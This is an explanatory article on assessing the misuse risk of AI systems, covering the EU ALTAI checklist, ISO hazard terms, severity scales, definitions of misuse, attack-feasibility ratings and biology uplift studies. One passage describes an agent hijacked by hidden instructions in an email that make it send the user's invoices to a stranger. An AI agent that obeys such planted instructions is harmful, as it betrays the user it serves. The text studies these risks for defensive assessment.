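# Assessing misuse risk and grading the severity of harm for AI systems

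## Basic terms of risk and two questions in a European checklist

Assessing the misuse risk of an AI system means estimating how likely people are to use it in harmful ways and how badly they could hurt someone if they do. Such assessments apply to ordinary products, such as lane-keeping software for cars, and to general-purpose models that write text or code for anyone who asks. Both the system's developers and the companies and public bodies that deploy it are responsible for assessing this risk.

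*The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, a July 2020 self-assessment questionnaire by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, covers both misuse risk and the severity of harm. The group arranged its questions under seven requirements, the second of which is technical robustness and safety. Under that requirement's "General Safety" heading, the group asks whether an organisation has assessed the "risk of possible malicious use, misuse or inappropriate use" of its system. It then asks whether the organisation has defined "safety criticality levels (e.g. related to human integrity)" for the possible consequences of faults or misuse. A criticality level is a class that engineers assign to a function or failure according to its possible consequences, and it determines how strict the safety requirements must be. Human integrity is the wholeness of a person's body and mind.

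### Who wrote the questions, and what standing they have

The European Commission set up the expert group in June 2018. It had 52 members from civil society, universities and industry, according to the group's website for the list, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. In April 2019 the group presented ethics guidelines, the last chapter of which contained a first version of the questionnaire. The pilot ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). Registered organisations answered a survey, others sent comments through an online forum, and the experts held fifty in-depth interviews with selected organisations. The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* reports over 350 participants. The list was finished two years after the group was set up.

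Seven members, including people from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the insurer AXA, revised the robustness and safety requirement in depth. The pilot had shown that the first version of the list was too long and too vague. The High-Level Expert Group on AI therefore shortened it and tried to limit adjectives open to interpretation, but the final text still contains the phrase "inappropriate use".

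Using the list is voluntary. The High-Level Expert Group on AI offers it as a tool for self-assessment and invites organisations to pick the questions that suit their system and sector and to add others. In a disclaimer, the group's members say they do not guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements. They add that the text reflects their own opinion and is not an official position of the Commission. The guidelines behind the list have since gained some indirect standing. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) names them among the approaches that the European Union's 2024 AI Act takes into account.

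### What the list leaves open

The checklist's glossary has more than forty entries, including data poisoning (slipping bad data into a system's training set) and penetration test (an authorised mock cyberattack). It has no entry for risk, malicious use, misuse, inappropriate use, human integrity or criticality, the terms that matter in the two questions.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI at least hints at what human integrity means in the section on privacy, which mentions the right to the integrity of the person and explains that it covers mental and physical integrity. But the document also uses "integrity" in a technical sense. A few lines above the two questions, it is a property of the AI system that attackers might damage, and in the section on data it is a property of data. Someone who works through the list in order meets the technical sense first.

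The experts name three kinds of use when they ask about risk, but only "faults or misuse" when they ask about criticality levels. A company that takes "misuse" to mean a customer's honest mistake could therefore grade the consequences of mistakes but not of deliberate abuse, and believe it had answered the second question in full.

The document also contains no method. Just above the two questions, the experts ask whether the organisation has defined "risks, risk metrics and risk levels" for each use case, which leaves the choice of metrics and levels to the organisation. They don't specify a number of levels or provide a formula or worked example, though the web version has explanatory notes for many of the questions. *E-LENS*, a 2025 paper on checking AI systems against ethical requirements, relays the criticism, mainly with industry in mind, that the list lacks actionable recommendations.

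Omitting a scale has some justification, because the checklist was meant to cover every sector and a scale that suits a care robot would probably suit a credit-scoring program badly. But the omission makes answers hard to compare. A company that spent months on estimates and one that just wrote "low" in a box can both truthfully answer yes.

### Hazard, harm and likelihood

Product safety engineers have long had a settled vocabulary for risk. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.

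In a robot lawnmower that steers by camera, the hazard is the spinning blade, which can cut whether or not anyone is nearby. If a child plays on the lawn while the mower runs, the child is exposed to the hazard, which ISO/IEC would call a hazardous situation. If the software mistakes the child's bare foot for grass and the mower drives on, that is a hazardous event, and the resulting cut is the harm. An assessor has to keep these steps apart because each has its own probability.

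For AI systems, the definition of harm must also include damage to rights. The first article of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists protecting fundamental rights among the Act's purposes, along with protecting health and safety. Harm in this wider sense is actual damage to people, property, rights or the environment. If the mower's camera films the neighbours in their garden and the owner keeps the pictures, the neighbours suffer a harm to their privacy even though no one is physically injured.

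Likelihood is how probable an event is. An assessor can state it as a probability, as a yearly frequency or as a rank such as "low". ISO/IEC break the likelihood of harm down into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. With fictitious figures for the mower, the calculation goes like this:

- Exposure: the average owner runs the mower ten times a season with a child on the lawn, although the manual forbids it.
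- Hazardous event: in one of every 5,000 such runs, the mower fails to recognise a foot and drives at it.
- Avoidance: in half of those cases the child pulls the foot away in time.

Multiplying gives 10 × 1/5,000 × 1/2 = 1/1,000, or one injury a season for every thousand mowers. If the maker has sold 10,000 of them, it should expect about ten injuries a season.

This sum needs a unit, because "one in a thousand" is meaningless until the assessor says whether it is per run, per mower or per season. The maker's ten injuries and the single owner's one in a thousand are the same estimate for different units. Misuse affects only the exposure figure. If owners followed the manual, exposure would be zero and so would injuries of this kind, however poor the software, so an assessor who assumes that customers obey the manual has in effect set the likelihood to zero before starting.

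### Severity and risk

Severity is how bad a consequence is if it happens, whatever its likelihood. Losing a toe is worse than getting a cut that needs stitches, and it is just as bad for the injured child whether such accidents happen once a decade or every week. It is easy to call a consequence "moderate" because it seems far-fetched, but someone who then also enters a low likelihood has counted the improbability twice.

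*Article 3* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, defines risk as a "combination" of how probable harm is and how severe it would be. The 2014 guide uses almost the same wording. *Risk*, from the European Union Agency for Railways, reproduces a similar definition from the EU's 2023 product safety regulation, which adds that a hazard causes the harm. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the AI Act shows that the EU's July 2026 amendments left the Act's definition unchanged.

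The definition leaves open whether "combination" means multiplying two numbers, looking up a cell in a table, or relying on a committee's overall judgement. Article 3 defines 68 terms, but not harm or severity.

Risk has other definitions too. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers starts with a general one, the likelihood that a source of hazard turns into actual harm, and then turns to the definition in the Act. The general definition alone leaves out severity, so a grazed knee and a death would be equal risks if they were equally likely. The definition in ISO's risk-management vocabulary, which InterPARES Trust quotes in *ISO 73, 2009*, is more distant still. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". That effect can be good or bad, and the objectives may be a company's financial ones. A firm using this vocabulary may well record lawsuits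 and lost sales under "misuse risk", whereas the experts behind ALTAI were asking about consequences for people. Anyone relying on a risk rating therefore needs to know whose loss it describes.

### Expected harm

The most literal way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them. Expected harm is the likelihood of each possible outcome multiplied by the size of the harm, summed over all the outcomes:

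expected harm = p₁ × h₁ + p₂ × h₂ + …

Here p is the likelihood of an outcome and h is the size of its harm. Suppose that of the ten mower injuries a season, nine are cuts, which each take a child ten days to recover from, and one is a lost toe, which takes a hundred. A rival firm has also sold 10,000 mowers, and they cause more accidents, but only cuts.

| | Cuts per season (10 days each) | Lost toes per season (100 days each) | Expected harm per season |
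|---|---|---|---|
| First mower | 9 | 1 | 190 days |
| Rival mower | 19 | 0 | 190 days |

In the first row, the one lost toe accounts for more of the total than the nine cuts together. This is typical of expected harm, where a rare outcome can dominate if it is bad enough, and is one reason assessors of AI systems spend time on improbable events. The 190 days average about 27 minutes for each of the 10,000 owners, but no family experiences anything like that, because nearly all of them lose nothing and one child loses a toe.

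The two mowers also have the same expected harm, but many people would not regard them as equally acceptable. A parent or regulator may want to rule out permanent injury even if that means more stitches. Expected harm cannot reflect that preference, so an assessor who reports only that figure leaves out information the reader might need.

The choice of unit matters as well. A hundred days is a fair estimate of how long the wound takes to heal, but the loss of the toe is permanent. If the assessor counts a permanent loss as a thousand days, the first mower scores 1,090 days against 190 for its rival, and the two are no longer tied. No measurement can show which weight is right, so even an exact formula gives an answer that depends on a prior value judgement.

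### Grades and measured quantities

Recovery days, injuries per season and euros of damage are measured quantities. Twenty days are twice as long as ten, even when converted to hours. Most assessments of severity use a weaker, ordinal scale, whose grades have an order but no fixed distance between them. A four-grade scale for the mower might use 1 for a graze, 2 for a cut that needs stitches, 3 for a lost toe and 4 for death. Grade 4 is worse than grade 2, but not necessarily twice as bad.

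The result of adding such grades depends on the numbers chosen as labels. If one mower has caused a graze and a death, and another has caused two lost toes, the first scores 1 + 4 = 5 on the scale above and the second scores 3 + 3 = 6, so the second looks worse. If the top grade were labelled 10 instead of 4, the order of the grades would stay the same, but the first mower would score 11 and look worse than the second, which would still score 6. Averaging the grades, or multiplying a severity grade by a likelihood grade, has the same problem.

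An assessor can still use grades to say that one injury is at least as bad as another, to count the injuries at grade 3 or above, to report the worst grade that occurred, or to set a rule that no foreseeable misuse may lead to grade 4. It also helps to tie the grades to something a second person can check. Assessors may interpret "low likelihood" differently unless it is defined as, say, "fewer than one injury a year per 10,000 mowers". Adding up grades defined this way is still a mistake, but two assessors can at least find out whether they disagree about the facts or only about the word.

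People often use grades because they have no measurements, even though measured quantities allow much more. There may be no accident records for a product that is not yet on sale, and no agreed unit for humiliation or fear. Harm to rights is even harder to measure. The description of a research project with Carnegie Mellon University, *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept*, points to a puzzle in the AI Act. A term that combines probability and severity implies numbers, but the Act also applies it to fundamental rights, which bring in a qualitative view. We can count the neighbours whom the mower's camera filmed, but it is much less clear what number to put on each one's loss of privacy, so it is more honest to use a grade.

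ALTAI asks for both measurements and grades without distinguishing them. "Risk metrics" suggests measured quantities, while "risk levels" and "safety criticality levels" are ordinal scales. An organisation that answers all these questions has to decide for itself which of its answers are measurements and which are grades.

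## Malicious use, misuse and inappropriate use

An assessor answering the ALTAI question on misuse has to sort harmful uses into kinds before estimating how likely they are, because each kind requires different evidence. The High-Level Expert Group on AI gives little help with this. It does not define its three terms, and in an earlier question about resilience it lists "attacks, misuse, inappropriate or malicious use", which suggests that attacking a system is different from using it maliciously.

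### Two tests

Malicious use, misuse and inappropriate use differ mainly in whether the user intends harm or a crime and whether the use departs from the intended purpose, meaning what the provider says the system is for. The robot lawnmower gives examples of three of the four combinations, and an app that makes fake nude pictures is an example of the fourth.

| | Within the intended purpose | Outside the intended purpose |
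|---|---|---|
| No harm intended | An owner mows an empty lawn | An owner ignores the manual and mows while a child plays on the lawn |
| Harm intended | A pupil uses a "nudification" app to humiliate a classmate | An owner uses the mower's camera to spy on the neighbours |

Malicious use covers the whole bottom row, and misuse in the broad sense covers the whole right-hand column. The owner who spies on the neighbours is an example of both.

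Inappropriate use has no cell of its own because it can fall within or outside a system's stated purpose. The user means well, but the system does not suit the setting or the people. For example, a campsite might buy a mower designed for fenced gardens and let it run among the tents. If the manual limits the mower to fenced gardens, the campsite is also misusing it. If the manual just says "mows grass", the campsite has stayed within the stated purpose, and the fault lies largely with the manual. The provider's wording determines whether a use departs from the purpose, but it does not change whether the mower's blade and software are suitable for a campsite.

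The nudification app shows why an assessor needs both tests. These apps turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that the vast majority explicitly target women. The pupil in the table is using the app exactly as its maker intended, so an assessor who looks only for departures from the intended purpose will find nothing wrong. EU law addresses this case by prohibiting the purpose itself. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists such apps as the Act's ninth prohibited practice, with effect from December 2026.

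Applying the second test requires care. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which sorts 1,901 AI incidents into intended use and misuse, instructs its coders to state the intended purpose in one clause, preferably from a passage that attributes it to the provider. They must not copy the purpose from incident databases, because those entries often record what the misuser wanted. Otherwise, a voice-cloning tool that criminals used for fraud could be recorded as a tool for fraud, and the fraud would no longer count as misuse.

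### Three definitions that disagree

The AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" in Article 3(13), which appears in its amended form in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. The use must depart from the intended purpose and result from something a provider could reasonably expect, either in how people behave or in how the system interacts with other software, such as another AI system. The definition doesn't mention intent, so on its wording it covers both crimes and honest mistakes if the provider should have expected them. It excludes harm within the stated purpose and uses that nobody could have expected. Article 3 doesn't separately define "reasonably foreseeable", and *Whose Risks Count?* tells its coders not to judge foreseeability, because it is a legal question.

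The definition matters mainly because of Article 9, on risk management for high-risk systems. Providers of these systems must first identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, as *Position* (2025) summarises the article. In the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), this step covers only use in line with the intended purpose. Providers must then estimate and evaluate the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. In practice they have to look for misuse from the start, because they can't estimate a risk they haven't identified. Teichmann, in *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, adds that the measures providers take must reflect the state of the art. These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the high-risk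 rules apply from December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as sorting job applications, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Car makers use a narrower definition of misuse. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the sensors or software aren't good enough for the situation. It defines misuse as "usage in a way not intended by the manufacturer or the service provider", but excludes deliberate alterations to the system and any use that is meant to cause harm. A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers attacks on a vehicle's security vulnerabilities.

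The remaining misuse is either direct or indirect. Direct misuse can itself make the car behave dangerously, as when a driver switches on a motorway function in a city and the car fails to react to a stop sign. Indirect misuse makes dangerous behaviour harder to control or an accident more severe, but can't cause the dangerous behaviour itself. ISO's example is a passenger who unbuckles the seat belt while the car drives itself.

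Bengio and colleagues use "misuse" in nearly the opposite way. They define risks from misuse as those "where actors deliberately use AI systems to cause harm", and treat "malicious use" as a synonym. They sort other harms into malfunctions and systemic risks, which arise from widespread deployment across society, though they note that the categories can overlap. Their definition has no purpose test, so under it the pupil with the nudification app is misusing the app.

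| Does it count as misuse? | AI Act (reasonably foreseeable misuse) | ISO 21448 | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | If foreseeable | Yes | No |
| Tricking a safeguard without wishing to hurt anyone | If foreseeable | Out of scope | No |
| Intentional harm outside the intended purpose | If foreseeable | No | Yes |
| Intentional harm within the intended purpose | No | No | Yes |

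No row has a "yes" in both of the last two columns. A company could therefore assess misuse thoroughly by the automotive definition without considering any case that Bengio and colleagues would call misuse. A customer or regulator learns very little from the statement "We have assessed the risk of misuse" unless the company says which definition it used.

### Four borderline cases

A driver may stop watching the road because the driver-assistance system works well. The driver means no harm but is not following the manual, which requires constant attention. ISO calls this indirect misuse, even if the driver falls asleep, and notes that misuse can result from overconfidence in the system. Good performance makes this misuse easier to foresee, because a driver who hasn't had to correct the car for months has little reason to keep checking it. Bengio and colleagues call this attitude automation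 bias, the tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny, and would not class it as misuse.

The case gets harder if the driver fools the car's attention check. GlobalSpec reproduces an example from the final draft of the standard, in which someone uses a substitute hand to deceive a sensor that checks for hands on the wheel. ISO calls this "feature abuse" and leaves it out of scope, although the driver may only want to rest. That exclusion is hard to defend when assessing likelihood. If thousands of drivers buy such a device, the behaviour is as predictable as dozing off, and the injuries are the same. The AI Act's definition would include it, but Article 9 doesn't bind car makers directly, because Article 2 leaves vehicles largely to EU vehicle legislation.

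**Someone stalks a partner with a family-location feature.** The result of the purpose test depends on how the provider describes the feature. The stalker is using it as described if the description is "see where your family is", but not if it adds "with their agreement". *Whose Risks Count?* avoids this difficulty by counting a case as misuse whenever the system "worked as designed but was turned to harm", so it would record this as misuse by the user.

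The intent test also has to be defined carefully, because the stalker may sincerely claim to be worried about the partner. The test works only if intending harm means intending the harmful act, in this case following someone without their consent. If the test required ill will, a stalker who believed their own excuse would be classed as making a mistake rather than as a malicious user. The stalker also has no duties as a deployer under the AI Act, which exempts people who use a system for purely personal purposes. Only the company behind the feature can assess this risk in advance.

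The standard example of inappropriate use is an agency running a face-matching tool on a population it was never tested on. The agency wants correct matches and may not know that the tool makes more errors on, say, teenagers or people from another region. Whether this is also misuse depends on the documentation, because the Act's definition of intended purpose includes the "specific context and conditions of use". If the provider wrote that it had tested the tool only on adults and that customers should use it only on adults, running it on teenagers is misuse. If the provider only promised that the tool would match faces, it isn't. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the main duty concerning misuse for deployers of high-risk systems, such as this agency, is to make sure they follow the instructions. If the instructions are vague, the agency can formally meet that duty even though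 people suffer false matches.

Bengio and colleagues would call the same event an out-of-distribution failure, meaning that the system fails on inputs unlike its training data. Both descriptions can be true, and an assessor should probably record both, since the agency and the provider can each act on the problem. If an agency goes further and changes what a system is for, such as by using software sold for sorting holiday photos to identify people in CCTV recordings, its legal position can also change. The European Commission warns in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) that deployers who turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one in this way may take on the provider's obligations.

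**A third party hijacks a user's AI agent.** A user asks an agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, to summarise the day's e-mails. One e-mail contains hidden instructions to send the user's invoices to a stranger, and the agent follows them. The user had no bad intent and used the agent for its purpose, so this is ordinary use on both tests. The e-mail's writer intended harm, but has no account with the service and has never used it.

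The tests work only if the assessor first decides whose conduct to examine. *Whose Risks Count?* has a separate entry for misuse by a third party, "an attacker or fraudster acting on or through the system". The AI Act is less clear. Sending a hostile e-mail is foreseeable human behaviour, but whether it is "use of an AI system" is debatable. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist inputs designed to make them err, so the problem falls under the provider's security duties. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, however, the Act doesn't require deployers to anticipate that someone will hijack or repurpose their agents. For estimating likelihood, third-party misuse belongs with malicious use, because how often it happens depends on the attacker and hardly at all on the user.

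### Do general-purpose models have an intended purpose?

Some lawyers doubt that the purpose test can work for a model that drafts contracts, writes code and answers medical questions. They argue that misuse is a departure from the intended purpose, meaning a particular use the provider had in mind, and that the provider of a general-purpose model had none. The AI Act gives this some support, since it defines such models by their ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and not by any purpose. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* bases a version of this argument on the difference between intending a use and merely making it possible. On that reading, most of the responsibility should pass from the provider to the deployer.

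Article 3(12) of the EU AI Act bases a system's intended purpose on the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation, all of which exist for general-purpose systems. The European Commission's non-binding draft guidelines add usage policies and terms of service to the list. If these materials together present a system as broadly applicable and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. For example, if a chatbot company's terms forbid sorting job applications but its advertisements show a recruiter doing so, recruitment is still one of the chatbot's intended purposes. DLA Piper (2026) interprets the guidelines as presuming that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and thinks this presumption may be difficult to rebut.

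The reply seems legally convincing, because a provider that advertises fifty uses can't plausibly claim that it intended none of them. *Whose Risks Count?* applies a similar principle when it forbids coders to mark a case as unclear just because nobody stated the purpose.

But the reply makes the boundary of misuse depend on how the provider words its policy and marketing. Suppose two companies build chatbots on the same model. One forbids medical diagnosis in its policy and never mentions it in its marketing, while the other advertises it. A user of each chatbot asks about chest pain, gets the same false reassurance and stays at home. The first case is misuse and the second is intended use, although the harm is the same. Broadening the stated purpose therefore moves harms from misuse to intended use without making anyone safer. Assessors are less likely to overlook a case if they list the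 ways people could get hurt before deciding which label applies to each.

Foreseeability is a further problem with general-purpose models. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every use when a system operates in an open-ended setting. Judging misuse by intent avoids the dispute about purpose, which may be one reason "misuse" so often means malicious use in writing about these models. But it also excludes the user with chest pain, who intended no harm, from the misuse assessment.

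### Accidents have rates, attackers choose

The kind of use also determines which methods can estimate its likelihood. Honest misuse resembles other accidents in that many people make similar mistakes under similar conditions, so past frequencies predict future ones reasonably well as long as the product and its users don't change much. ISO relies on this when it suggests using traffic statistics to derive an acceptable level of risk, such as one accident per a given number of kilometres.

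The standard's account of the inattentive driver shows how such an estimate works. Three things have to coincide: the driver isn't watching, the camera that monitors the driver fails to notice, and the car steers wrongly. With fictitious figures, suppose drivers look away 2% of the time, the camera misses this in 5% of cases, and the car makes a dangerous steering error once every 10,000 hours. If these events are independent, the combination occurs once in ten million hours of driving:

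0.02 × 0.05 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

Independence can fail even without an attacker. Low sun might blind both the road camera and the one that watches the driver, which would make the true figure higher. An engineer can measure that effect and correct for it.

Multiplying the probabilities of separate failures is meaningless when an attacker can make them happen together. Someone who knows which light pattern blinds both of a car's cameras can wait for a drowsy driver and shine it at the car, so that both cameras fail while the driver is inattentive. A flaw that appears once in ten million hours of normal driving can then appear whenever an attacker wants it to. Attackers also share methods that work and abandon those that defenders have blocked, so last year's frequency may be a poor predictor of next year's.

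Some malicious use is common enough to produce statistics. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, cited by Bengio and colleagues, 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. This figure helps estimate how many victims there already are, but it reflects the tools available at the time, and a free app that works better could make it obsolete within months. For malicious uses that have rarely or never happened, there may be no frequency to start from. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) instead starts with whether the system can serve the malicious purpose at all.

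Assessing the risk of inappropriate use mostly requires testing. Suppose the face-matching tool produces a false match in one of every 1,000 searches on the people it was tested on, but in one of every 50 on the agency's population. Over 10,000 searches, the agency should expect 200 false matches instead of ten. No attacker is involved, and the agency's staff may follow every instruction, so neither crime statistics nor records of user error would reveal the difference. The agency can find it by testing the tool on a sample of the people it intends to search for, before it relies on the results.

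## Judging how likely misuse is when someone chooses to do it

The agency with the face-matching tool can rely on its test because the faces don't react to being tested, but people who misuse a system on purpose do. If a chatbot company starts blocking fraudulent letters, some fraudsters give up, some keep trying, and others switch to a rival's chatbot or go back to writing the letters themselves. The company then records fewer cases, even if just as many people lose money. A past frequency of malicious use therefore goes out of date as attackers adapt. It is also incomplete because offenders hide what they do, so it partly reflects how good the company was at spotting them.

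Imagining how people might misuse a system is not a very reliable way to judge how likely misuse is. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s US government analysts feared the Soviets would break into American networks if encryption source code became public. The threat that emerged instead was criminals using encryption to hide their activities. One cause of such errors is mirroring, in which analysts assume that adversaries will misuse a system the way the analysts would.

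### Capability, intent and opportunity

Splitting the likelihood of misuse into capability, intent and opportunity helps because each needs different evidence. Capability is whether a person has the skill and resources for the misuse, intent is whether they want to commit it, and opportunity is whether they can reach the system and a victim without anyone stopping them.

Misuse requires motive, skill and opportunity. Suppose, with fictitious figures, that 10,000 people want to run a certain fraud, 1% of them have the skill, and half of those can reach victims. That makes 50 fraudsters. If an AI system raises the skilled share to 5%, there are 250, even if no more people want to commit the fraud. Even 250 is probably too low, because some people who previously found fraud too much trouble will want to try it once it is easy.

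Whether intent, skill or access matters most depends on the misuse. Stalking a partner with a family-location feature takes almost no skill, and the partner's phone is usually within reach, so the likelihood depends almost entirely on intent. Very few people want to build a biological weapon, and most of those who do lack the skill, so assessors concentrate on whether AI makes up for that lack.

Before releasing a system, developers can test how much it adds to people's ability to cause harm. They know much less about the people who might misuse it, whose skills, resources and intentions are hard to determine, as Goldstein and Sastry point out.

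### Ranking attacks by effort

Car makers can rank attacks without knowing how often they happen or anything about the attackers. The vehicle security standard ISO/SAE 21434 has engineers rate "attack feasibility", or how easily someone could carry out a given attack. *Attack Feasibility*, a glossary entry by the software vendor itemis, explains that "attackers don't roll dice" but choose the path that takes the least effort, so engineers rate how much effort an attack would take.

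The most detailed of the standard's three rating approaches uses five factors:

- the time needed to find a weakness and exploit it
- the attacker's specialist expertise
- the knowledge of the product that the attacker needs
- the window of opportunity, meaning how easily and for how long the attacker can get access
- the equipment

Engineers choose an option for each factor. According to No Magic's software documentation, each option has a number based on ISO/IEC 18045, a standard for evaluating IT security, and the sum of the chosen numbers determines the rating. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) lists four possible ratings, from "high" feasibility for a low-effort attack to "very low" for one that takes very high effort.

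The same method can rank misuse of other products. Here it is applied to the robot lawnmower's camera, with invented points and boundaries (0–9 is high feasibility, 10–19 medium, 20–29 low, and 30 or more very low):

| | Owner spies on the neighbours | Stranger takes over the camera | Same stranger, after a leak and with a ready-made tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Expertise | 0 | 6 | 0 |
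| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 0 | 31 | 8 |
| Feasibility | High | Very low | High |

The last two columns describe the same mower. Its design has not changed, but someone has leaked the maker's confidential documents and someone else has started selling a tool. Such a rating therefore needs a date and regular review. A chatbot that explains technical material well can have the same effect as the tool by reducing the expertise that other attacks require.

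Attackers choose their path, so the easiest one should determine the rating for the whole threat. If a camera has nine difficult ways in and one easy one, averaging the ten would understate the threat.

Adding the points works only if someone has correctly weighed, say, a month of work against an expert's help. Different weights could reverse the ranking of two attacks. The standard also offers three approaches, and companies that choose different ones may grade the same attack differently.

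The five factors cover capability and opportunity but leave out intent, which is a bigger problem for anyone who needs to estimate likelihood. Most parked cars have no scratches, even though scratching one is very easy. An engineer who enters "high feasibility" as "high likelihood" assumes that somebody wants to carry out the attack. This is reasonable caution for a car's brakes. For a general-purpose chatbot with hundreds of easy misuses, the same assumption would put nearly all of them in the top grade and would not help the assessor set priorities.

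### Plausibility: can the system do it at all?

Goldstein and Sastry designed the PPOu framework for general-purpose systems and named it after its three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use. The assessor picks a system and one malicious use, then asks whether the system can be used that way, how well it performs, and whether anyone uses it that way in practice. Ideas for malicious uses can come from experts, past misuse of similar technology or published lists of risks. The framework can't reduce uncertainty about a misuse that nobody has thought of.

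The usual way to judge plausibility is red-teaming, in which testers act as hostile users and try to get the system to do the harmful thing. They may give it extra tools or fine-tune it (train it further on the task). Developers can also use other AI systems to generate large numbers of test cases. Testers don't have to complete the misuse itself. For example, if a system can devise new harmless chemicals, it may also be able to devise harmful ones.

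A single success is enough for a positive result, but it doesn't show how often the system succeeds or whether a search engine would have done as well. Goldstein and Sastry describe a 2023 exercise in which MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. Policymakers took notice, although the exercise hadn't compared the chatbot with Google or any other tool.

Negative results are harder to interpret because the system may have an ability that the testers failed to bring out. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. They cite a study in which researchers improved a model's performance just by adding "Take a deep breath" to the prompt. A small team can easily miss something like this, but a large number of users may find it within days.

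Misuse can still succeed many times in wide use even if every attempt failed in testing. If testers make 300 independent attempts and all of them fail, they can be about 95% confident that the success rate is below 1% per attempt. But if users later make a million similar attempts, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 10,000 successes. The 1% limit also holds only if users try the same sorts of things as the testers.

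Testers can make a negative result stronger by fine-tuning the model for the task. If it still fails, it is unlikely to succeed by default. They can also add a safety margin by counting a near miss as plausible if later improvements could close the gap. Incentives are harder to fix. Employees who believe their company wants to release the product may play down what they find, and outside testers often have to sign non-disclosure agreements.

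### Performance: how well, and compared with what?

At the performance stage, researchers measure quality, reliability, cost and ease of use. The cheapest method is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions like a written exam. Benchmarks make it easy to compare systems, but the answers may have been in a model's training data, and scores are a poor guide to performance on messy practical work.

Experiments come closer to real conditions. In one that Goldstein and Sastry cite, researchers sent letters from supposed constituents to 7,132 US state legislators. Humans wrote some of the letters and a language model wrote the rest. The legislators' offices answered the AI-written letters only a few percent less often, so a campaigner could probably use such a model to fake public opinion. This approach is limited because researchers can't ethically give propagandists a new model to see what they do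 with it.

A strong result at this stage means a malicious person would have a good reason to use the system, though they may not use it. A weak result suggests they would choose something else, as long as the researchers tested the right version. Malicious users may get a variant without safeguards, so Goldstein and Sastry recommend testing several variants.

An AI system's ability to do a harmful task matters less if other tools do it equally well. Researchers therefore measure uplift, the increase in what a person can do with the system compared with what they can do with other available tools. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), safety researchers focus on whether that increase creates or amplifies a risk, while people who study human performance use "uplift" for any measurable improvement from access to AI. Readers need to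 know the people, task and comparison group to interpret an uplift figure.

How much a chatbot appears to help with misuse depends on what it is compared with. If ten companies offer equally helpful chatbots, each can truthfully report that its own adds nothing to what the other nine provide, even though the ten together have made the misuse much easier. Comparing a chatbot with the internet alone captures this combined effect, while comparing it with existing chatbots shows what one more release would change.

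### Uplift studies in biology

Biology has some of the most thorough uplift studies. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reviews two early ones. In an OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants, GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically non-significant advantage over the internet. An exercise by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without a language model.

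Three larger or longer studies appeared in 2026. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put novices in a real laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices problems to solve on a computer. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, asked non-experts to write attack plans, to test an Amazon model before its release. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

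| Study | Participants | Task | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory tasks that model the making of a virus | Internet without language models | 5.2% finished the core tasks with models, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Eight sets of computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest | Internet without language models | Accuracy of over 17% with models, about 5% without |
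| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts, about 140 of them in biology | Written plans, which experts graded without knowing who had used the model | Internet search | No "material uplift" in biology |

The lack of a significant difference in the laboratory trial is weak evidence that the models didn't help. The percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76, while Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success.

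The researchers also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they added after the trial. They estimated that people with models succeeded 1.4 times as often as people without them. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. People with models also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Modest help therefore seems more likely than none.

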